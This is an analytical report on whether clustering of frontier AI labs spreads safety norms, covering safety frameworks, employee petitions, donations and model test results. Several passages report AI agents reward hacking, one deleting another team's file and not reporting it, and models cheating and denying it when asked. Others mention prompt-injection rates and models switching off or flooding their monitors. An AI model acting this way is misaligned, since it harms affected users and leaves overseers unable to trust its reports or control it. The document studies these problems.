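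Poison pills helped executives keep their jobs, and golden parachutes and stock option backdating paid them. A safety test that delays a launch offers executives no such reward, so it may spread less easily between firms, even where people know each other well.

### What this predicts for AI labs

Rivals can easily find a published safety policy, and most people in the field now accept that a lab should have one. If these policies spread as the poison pill did, they should reach London or Hangzhou without much personal contact. This prediction would look wrong if labs near each other adopted them much earlier than equally advanced labs elsewhere, unless a local law or competition for staff explained the difference.

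A policy can also contain promises that people in the field disagree about, such as pausing training even if rivals carry on. A lab's leaders may want to know what people at neighbouring labs think before making such a promise. The labs in a city might then all make it or all refuse, as companies in Dallas and San Jose did with golden parachutes.

Proximity should matter more for unwritten habits, such as how hard a team looks for problems. Suppose two labs publish the same monitoring test. One team spends a month trying to provoke the model into switching its monitor off, and the other stops after the first clean result. If both report a pass, outsiders see no difference. These habits should be more alike among labs in one city than between cities, even where published policies are alike everywhere. Audia and Yao's results suggest that this similarity depends on how well people at the labs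 know each other, so a lab whose staff keep to themselves might not share its neighbours' habits.

The backdating studies support this prediction better for shortcuts than for careful work. Companies hid backdating because exposure would disgrace them, so it could spread only between people who trusted each other. A careful team has less to hide and can describe its methods at a distant conference, although some of its skill is still easiest to learn in person. Clustering may therefore help labs copy shortcuts, such as rerunning a failed test with an easier setup, more than it helps them copy thorough testing.

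Outside evaluators, like auditors, see the confidential methods of several labs and depend on those labs for work or access. While the rules are vague, an evaluator that has accepted two days of testing at one lab may tell the next that two days is normal. Under stricter rules, the same evaluator could start rejecting shortcuts, perhaps before the labs' own staff stopped passing them on to other labs.

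Auditors reversed course after a 2002 law raised the penalties for false accounts and stopped them from trading leniency for other business. The White House accord carries no legal penalties, so the auditors that labs hire under it will for now be more like auditors before that law.

Evaluators are also smaller than the big audit firms. If all of an evaluator's staff work in one office, leniency that spreads there could affect every lab it examines, including distant ones. If a larger evaluator had offices in San Francisco and London, Mohliver's findings suggest that their standards would diverge. The evaluator could check for this by having both offices assess the same model without seeing each other's results.

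## How safety frameworks spread and how alike the labs became

If frontier safety frameworks spread the way the poison pill did, distance should hardly have slowed them. The dates when companies published their first frameworks are a rough test of this.

### Who published, and when

METR, the non-profit that OpenAI asked to examine the July 2026 hack, is based in Berkeley. It proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

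In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and the original sixteen had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed.

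No law required a framework before August 2025, so the last column of the table lists only promises.

| Company | Headquarters | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Earlier joint promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | September 2023 | 0 | None |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | December 2023 | 3 | None |
| Google DeepMind | London | May 2024 | 8 | None, but it signed at Seoul days later |
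| Meta | Bay Area | February 2025 | 17 | Seoul |
| Microsoft | Seattle area | February 2025 | 17 | Seoul |
| Amazon | Seattle area | February 2025 | 17 | Seoul |
| xAI | Bay Area | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | 17 (draft), 23 (final) | Seoul |
| Mistral | Paris | None by June 2026 | Over 32 | Seoul |
| Z.ai | Beijing | None by June 2026 | Over 32 | Seoul |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | None by December 2025 | Over 26 | Seoul |
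| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | None by June 2026 | Over 32 | None |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | None by June 2026 | Over 32 | None |

The June 2026 entries come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Z.ai's entry is disputed. In an earlier comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that Z.ai had published a framework and begun to apply it. But METR found no framework from Z.ai in December 2025, and the institute found none in 2026. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MiniMax and another Chinese company, 01.AI, joined later.

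### Neighbours, a deadline or the law

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, which fits the idea that neighbours copy each other. But Meta and xAI had both frameworks as nearby examples from December 2023, and neither published its own for another 14 months. Google DeepMind, in London, published nine months before both. If two nearby examples were enough, as in the five-lab example of complex contagion, Meta and xAI should have published much sooner.

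The order in which the labs published their safety frameworks is weak evidence about how geography shaped their spread. Four of the five leading Western labs have their headquarters in the Bay Area, so if the five had published in random order, there would have been a 60% chance that the first two were both from there (4/5 × 3/4).

The Seoul deadline explains the timing of the frameworks better than geographic clustering does. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere in Toronto and G42 in Abu Dhabi all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Companies that far apart are unlikely to have chosen the same month by watching their neighbours.

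The promise carried no penalty, however, and several companies broke it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, names six signatories that had not produced one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on devices. The other 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework by December 2025.

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework |
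|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 7 | 6 |
| Elsewhere in the United States | 3 | 2 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Other countries | 7 | 4 |

The Bay Area had the highest publication rate, with six of its seven companies publishing, but the numbers are small. If location made no difference and the 12 publishers were a random draw from the 20 signatories, the draw would include at least six of the seven Bay Area companies about 11% of the time. This counts Google DeepMind as a London company. If it counts as Californian, because its parent is, the Bay Area's record becomes seven out of eight, and the chance of a rate at least that high falls to about 5%. Leaving out the three Chinese signatories instead raises the original 11% to 28%. So there may be a Bay Area effect, but it could easily be a difference between China and everywhere else.

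Companies in the same city also behaved differently. In Abu Dhabi, G42 published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. Inflection AI was the only Bay Area signatory without a framework. It had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before the Seoul summit, so its lack of a framework may have little to do with norms.

Legal duties took effect too late to explain any of the first frameworks directly. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies could anticipate these rules, though, and the law may have influenced later versions more. Meta revised its framework on 14 July 2025, xAI on 20 August and Google DeepMind on 22 September, according to a Future of Life Institute (2025) comparison.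 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect.

Mistral had no public safety framework in June 2026, although it had signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice and has its headquarters in the EU. The code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but not to publish them in full, so Mistral may have one that outsiders can't see.

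The Chinese labs lack frameworks but are still subject to rules. Chinese law requires content labelling and incident reporting, which gives companies there a stronger baseline of accountability than Western ones on some measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Some labs also take safety measures without a published policy. The September and October 2026 headlines in Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, include a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model and a new safety department at ByteDance.

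Proximity may have mattered most at the beginning. METR, which proposed frameworks, and the first two labs to publish them were all in the Bay Area. Companies elsewhere then promised in the Seoul commitments to do much the same. On this reading, the cluster helped produce the practice and the commitments spread it. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic might have adopted METR's idea even if the two had been far apart.

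### What the frameworks contain

Two companies can promise quite different things in their frameworks. METR found nine elements that recur across the 12 frameworks. All 12 include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy of it. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine give conditions for holding back a release.

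The more demanding elements are less common. Eight of the frameworks have conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A lab that stopped running the monitoring test after one clean result would not meet that commitment.

The frameworks also focus on similar dangers, mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's 2025 version added manipulation and misalignment, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. So London-based Google DeepMind covered a broader range of risks than Meta, a Bay Area neighbour of OpenAI and Anthropic.

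METR counts an element as present whether the company gives it a sentence or several pages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is in charge, with equal weight on each of these four areas. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

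Scores across the 12 companies ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The other three Bay Area labs were OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21% and xAI at 16%, so the Bay Area scores covered 18 points of the 26-point range. Google DeepMind scored 20%, one point below Meta, while OpenAI was 12 points above Meta.

Even Anthropic and OpenAI, one point apart overall, reached their scores in different ways.

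| What the framework promises | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% |
| A standing committee that advises on safety | 10% | 90% |
| Oversight by a committee of the board | 25% | 90% |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | 90% | 25% |
| Sharing safety information with peers and governments | 90% | 10% |

Although they are neighbours, neither had adopted the other's most distinctive safeguards. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its rivals would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so a lab can appoint them without tacit know-how from a neighbour.

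The scores measure what companies promise in public, so they would underrate a careful lab with a thin document and overrate one that ignores a detailed document. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. But if nearby labs were copying much of each other's frameworks, these limits probably would not hide it.

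### The same things missing

The frameworks resemble each other more in what they leave out. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored 10% or less. All 12 scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. The median score on measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

An element that all the frameworks share can hide a gap that many of them also share. METR found some form of accountability in every framework, but Stelling and colleagues scored seven companies at 0% on internal audit and eight at 0% on having an executive in charge of risk.

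Proximity can't explain why the 12 companies all leave out the same things, because they are spread from Seattle to Abu Dhabi and South Korea. The result still looks like the monoculture that critics of concentration fear. The companies may have used the same few documents as models, or the missing methods may not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues think the second explanation fits risk analysis, where even the best provisions add up to only 39%.

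It fits the search for unknown risks less well. The first version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated programme for finding new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Neighbouring labs could have copied the programme but did not, and OpenAI came to share their gap when it dropped the commitment from the later version.

### The retreat from promises to pause

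METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework from September 2023 to May 2025, four more from February to May 2026, and then version 3.4. The biggest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 removed Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for removing it.

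According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some labs had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The institute doesn't date each change, so its report can't show that the others were following Anthropic's example.

Labs had begun to weaken other promises before February 2026. In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed ability thresholds that had been in its draft. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. In September Google DeepMind replaced several specific thresholds with looser ones. For example, it had defined a dangerous acceleration of AI progress with a figure, such as twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, but now compared progress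 only with "historical rates". It also stopped naming the internal councils that would review its decisions.

The new version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify a release by how little it added to the risk competitors had already created. Under its 2025 version, Anthropic might similarly lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Meta's most serious threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible.

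Provisions like these let one lab's weakness spread to others without any personal contact. Suppose a lab in Hangzhou releases a model that can help with cyberattacks. A San Francisco lab with a similar model can then argue that its release adds little risk. Once it releases the model, a London lab can cite both releases. Each lab has followed its own framework. Stelling and colleagues report that some researchers fear this kind of collective weakening, while the Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

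The competitor clauses fit the third view well, since they depend on what rivals release, wherever the rivals are. Local influence is still possible. Leaders at several labs might have found it easier to drop a promise after hearing privately that others were about to do the same, but that wouldn't appear in the published record.

Some of the revisions strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to more risks from models used inside the company, and Meta added provisions on loss of control, which its 2025 version lacked. The main labs have therefore become more alike in the dangers their frameworks cover and in their reluctance to stop alone.

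### How the models behave

Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, launched a public tracker of its results on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing its task, or oversteps the task's limits to complete it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

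Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results for 20 models on this test. Each model goes through each of 25 scenarios several times, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. The table lists some of these scores alongside the labs' framework scores and their overall July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute.

| Lab | Headquarters | Framework score, 2025 | Overall grade, 2026 | Runs with cheating, late 2026 |
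|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | 34% | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | 33% | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | London | 20% | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | Bay Area | 16% | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two San Francisco labs, made the seven models that cheated least. This could reflect a shared local norm, though xAI is also nearby and its model cheated in about half of its runs. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Nvidia is in the Bay Area, and the other two are in Beijing.

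Models from the same company differed just as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google DeepMind made both under the same framework. Their 55-point gap is wider than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5. A company's norms are unlikely to change that much between models, so how each model was built, including its size and training, must explain much of the difference.

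Small differences in the scores may also be due to chance. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, the top of which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the industry. It sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

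Models rank differently on another of Gray Swan's tests, so a lab can evidently be careful about one danger and much less careful about another. This test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, followed by the Claude models, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time.

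### Do similar documents go with similar conduct?

Among the four labs in the table, those with better frameworks tended to have models that cheated less. When each lab is ranked by its best score in the table, the two rankings differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. But two unrelated rankings of four labs would agree at least that closely one time in six, and Google DeepMind drops from third place to last if Gemini 3.8 Flash's score is used instead. Stelling and colleagues also scored frameworks from 2025, while Gray Swan tested models from late 2026.

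The Future of Life Institute's grades cover more of what labs do, including outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and responses to incidents. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, the highest of the nine companies, and xAI scored 0.65, the third lowest. Both are Bay Area companies, so the region had almost the full range of grades. The three failing companies were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

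These grades average the judgments of seven experts and depend partly on how open a company is with the institute. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the five companies that did took the top five places. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a lab could do good safety work and still lose marks on both indicators.

xAI's late assessment of Grok 4 shows most directly that a document can coexist with different conduct, because the company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. A published framework is therefore evidence of a policy, not of a norm.

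### What would show a shared blind spot

Cheating may be a flaw that the labs' models share. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

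A shared training method is a plausible cause. Developers everywhere use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal, and a model that finds a shortcut to the reward may learn to take it. Researchers can read about this method anywhere, so labs could share this weakness without being near each other. The wide spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that labs using the same broad method can control the problem to very different degrees. OpenAI's agents caused the best-known case of cheating in July, and four months later the company had the model with the lowest rate.

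However, neither the frameworks nor Gray Swan's scores can reveal a blind spot, and a flaw that every lab knows about doesn't count as one. METR and Stelling et al. compared what companies promise to test, while Gray Swan gave every model its own private set of tasks.

An outside evaluator could look for shared blind spots by building models with hidden faults and asking several labs to find them. Suppose there are 100 faults and two labs each miss 20. If their errors are independent, both labs should miss about four of the same faults, but if they miss the same 20, they have a shared blind spot. Comparing pairs of labs in San Francisco with pairs split between San Francisco and London would show whether neighbouring labs are more likely to miss the same faults.

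## Joint petitions by employees of rival labs

Published frameworks and test scores show little about what a lab's staff expect of it. Joint letters by employees of competing labs show more, because the signatories state the same expectation despite working for different employers. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning or delaying a launch, so a letter is better evidence that people share a view than that they would enforce it.

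### Three letters

In June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. One organiser was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, according to the NZ Herald.

The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information after every other route had failed. Vox had exposed OpenAI's exit terms weeks earlier. Four of the five signatories who still worked at a lab withheld their names. California's SB 53 later met part of the request for anonymous reporting by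 requiring large developers to provide an internal channel.

The second letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", came out in February 2026 during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". In it, Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" behind the same two limits. More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI signed early on, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group.

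*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. By then the government had cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company.

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signatories thought that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier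 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The July statement was partly the work of management. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

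| | June 2024 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | Nearly 900 by 10 March | 1,134 on the first day |
| Share who were anonymous | 46% | About half, when it had 450 | 24% on the first day |
| Whom they addressed | AI companies | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | US government |

The fall in anonymity suggests that signing had become safer, which makes sense because two of the employers had endorsed the July statement. Fewer people signed the February letter, but it is better evidence of a norm because signing it seems to have been riskier. Its signatories were asking their own employers to turn down a customer and take a competitor's side. About half of the first 450 thought this risky enough to stay anonymous, according to figures in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

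The July signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz quotes Soares at length in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and replies that a blunter text would have lost many signatures. More than a thousand people agreed that the option to slow down should exist, but may not have agreed on when to use it.

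### Who signed in July

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub saved on the first day, gives an employer for every signatory, including the 267 anonymous ones. The table compares these counts with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn that day, which Mowshowitz quotes from Andrew Trask.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories per 100 staff |
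|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2 |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9 |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No reliable figure for AI staff | |
| All others | 18 | 2% | | |

The rates are rough, partly because LinkedIn totals depend on what people put in their profiles. Some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, so DeepMind's true rate is probably lower than 1.9. The list includes recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers.

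Even so, the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large for these problems to explain easily. Both are in the same city and hire from the same pool, yet Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign. OpenAI's rate was less than twice that of London-based Google DeepMind. If mixing outside work had made San Francisco's AI researchers think alike, the signing rates at the two San Francisco labs should have been closer. Sorting could explain the gap, since people who worry about AI risk tend to choose Anthropic. Employees also need less courage to sign a statement when their chief executive's name is near the top.

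xAI, the other major Bay Area lab, had nobody on the first-day list. Mowshowitz called it the only conspicuous absence. Its staff could have signed online in a minute, and they lived near hundreds of people who did. The Chinese labs had no signatories either, but their absence says less about distance, because their employees had little reason to petition the American government and might have taken a risk by doing so. One anonymous person from Mistral signed. Most of the other 17 worked at smaller American companies, such as Thinking Machines Lab, or at Microsoft and Amazon.

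Some of the list's signatories may work in London rather than the Bay Area. Google DeepMind has around 2,000 employees in the UK, about a fifth of its LinkedIn total. If they signed at the same rate as their colleagues elsewhere, nearly 40 of Google's 191 signatories were in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have London staff too. This is only a guess, because the list doesn't give cities. If it did, a researcher could compare Anthropic's staff in San Francisco with those doing similar work in London to separate the effect of the city from that of the employer.

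Agreement on pacing didn't extend to other safety questions. Four days before the July statement, a group of companies including Nvidia and Amazon had published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that OpenAI signed the letter later, while Anthropic published a separate position that stressed the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Meta's leadership was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed the pacing statement, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

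### Political donations

Donations cost money, so they are a better guide than signatures to how strongly staff hold a view. For Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Pho and Waldron (2026) went through federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had given to the same two congressional candidates, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, who had championed New York's law on frontier labs.

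On the other side, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, and to a committee that supports Trump. A committee linked to Leading the Future spent $6 million against Bores. The network told WIRED (2026) that it supports federal rules for AI and opposes only policies it thinks would stifle innovation.

Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000, and 45 Anthropic employees gave him $254,000. The average was between $5,000 and $6,000 at each company, partly because federal law caps direct donations, so the number of donors is more informative than the total amount. The table compares the number of donors with the same LinkedIn staff totals, which are too high for most of the period because both companies were growing.

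| Per 1,000 staff | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the July statement on the first day | 96 | 32 |
| Gave directly to Bores | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gave directly to Wiener | 6 | 1.6 |

More of Anthropic's staff than OpenAI's took part on every measure, and the gap was wider for donations than for signatures. But donors at both labs supported the same candidates, and those at OpenAI did so in opposition to their company's president. Loyalty to a local politician can't be the main reason for the donations, since Bores was running in New York and attracted about as many donors as Wiener did.

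Unlimited gifts to political committees depend much more on a few rich individuals. Five Anthropic employees gave $2.2 million to Public First, a committee that supports AI regulation, while one Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000 of the $320,000 that Mission Local traced to DeepMind staff. OpenAI staff gave nearly $600,000 to Bores, Wiener and the committees backing Bores, a little over 1% of what the Brockmans gave.

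Many of the same people appear on several lists. Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI each gave $5,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Brockman's committee, and all three signed the July statement. Daniel Ziegler signed the 2024 letter as a former OpenAI employee. Later, as an Anthropic researcher, he gave $790,000 to a committee backing Bores and signed again in 2026. The shared norm may be strong within a fairly small group and much weaker among their colleagues. Fewer than one in 100 employees at either lab gave directly to Bores.

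### Did the companies change course?

The February letter had different results at the two companies it addressed. Hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected. Within days OpenAI was renegotiating, and Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026). The new wording barred intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, though the two sides had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change.

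Staff had publicly questioned OpenAI's deal, and customers had cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, as The Decoder reported. No one outside OpenAI can tell whether the staff's objections or the cancellations mattered more. The change did not satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work and resigned over the deal.

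In April 2026, despite opposition from its staff, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, sent the chief executive a letter of protest that same day, according to The Decoder. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, tried internally to get safeguards added and resigned when that failed, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

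A similar protest succeeded in 2018, when Google declined to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, after hundreds of employees objected and several resigned. Nolan (2026) cites the contrast between the two episodes as evidence that staff at Google have lost power. But even the 2018 protest did not stop the work, because Amazon and Microsoft took it over. If a norm binds only one company, the contract may just move to a competitor, which is why the organisers of the February letter wanted Google and OpenAI to refuse together.

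Staff seem to have had more success influencing OpenAI's political positions. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after researchers criticised the group. Curi adds that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent auditing. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

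OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology rather than to staff pressure, and the timing partly supports this. On 2 June, well before the July statement and the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI proposed a federal law based on those of California, New York and Illinois (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The proposal would also have stopped states from making their own rules, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to support it. Sources close to the labs told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour.

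The cancelled donation is the best evidence of staff influence, because researchers had objected to that particular group. The bills are weaker evidence, because both safety-minded researchers and executives who wanted predictable rules could have supported them. Staff did not get a lab to run a test or delay a model in either case. OpenAI also had limits on what it would accept from staff. The three people it dismissed in October had all signed the July statement, though so had its chief scientist and more than 300 other colleagues.

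### Proximity and other explanations

Researchers at rival labs could have come to share these views without living near each other, because many of them have the same professional background. John Schulman, Jan Leike and Chris Olah, who signed in July, all used to work at OpenAI. Of the seven people who signed the 2024 letter by name, at least three signed again two years later. Neel Nanda was still at Google DeepMind, while Ziegler and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI, were by then at Anthropic. These signatories may have formed their views years before they became competitors.

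Scarce skills help explain why staff were willing to speak. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that these employees have "talent that's hard to replace" and considerable power in the labour market. That power depends partly on California's ban on noncompetes and on having other labs nearby, so location affects how safe employees feel about objecting, but not what they object to. Their labour market power also can't explain why Google refused to change its position, unless its AI researchers are easier to replace than OpenAI's.

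Events in the preceding months probably explain the statement's timing. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and in June the company called for a way to coordinate a pause. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, a week before the statement came out. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the non-profit Evitable, who guessed that many signatories felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. But the news reached London and xAI's offices as quickly as it reached Anthropic's, so it doesn't explain why the signing rates differed so much.

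Online contact may have had some of the effects that the case for concentration attributes to dinners. If people wait for others to take a risky step first, as in the threshold model, a published list lets a researcher with no friends at other labs see hundreds who already have. It also helps when two labs would each wait if they trusted the other to wait. The February letter made this argument about the Pentagon's attempt to play the companies off against each other: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Schulman gave a similar reason for signing in July, saying the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate.

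Personal contact could still have mattered before the list became public. The July statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,324 by 2 August, so five days of worldwide publicity added only 190. Most signatories had probably heard about it privately before it was published. Friends at different labs may have told each other in person, but colleagues could also have shared it on a company's internal chat, which reaches staff in London as easily as those nearby. The large differences between companies are easier to explain if it spread through internal chat.

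## What regional diversification would change

Regional diversification, a wider spread of frontier labs or safety organisations across cities and legal systems, can take quite different forms. Existing labs might open branch offices or move to another legal system, independent labs might start up elsewhere, or safety organisations might work elsewhere. When a San Francisco lab opens a London office, the new staff read the same internal messages and run the same monitoring test as their colleagues in California, so the lab still has one set of methods.

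### Four kinds of diversification

Suppose all the San Francisco labs run the version of the monitoring test that misses models that flood their monitors with harmless records. A branch office in London would put one of these labs in contact with Google DeepMind and British safety researchers, and someone there may already know about the flaw. If nobody does, the office wouldn't help, because it would use the same test and answer to the same managers. Its staff would come under British employment law, but the lab's duties over its models would barely change, and the lab would have no new competitors.

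An independent lab in Paris might design its own test and catch the flaw, or it might copy the San Francisco test from a published policy. Even if it found the flaw, its staff would have fewer friends in San Francisco to warn. The EU's AI Act would apply to the lab, but it also applies to San Francisco labs that offer their models in the EU. The Paris lab would also be another competitor that might release a model first, which would make it riskier for the others to delay a release.

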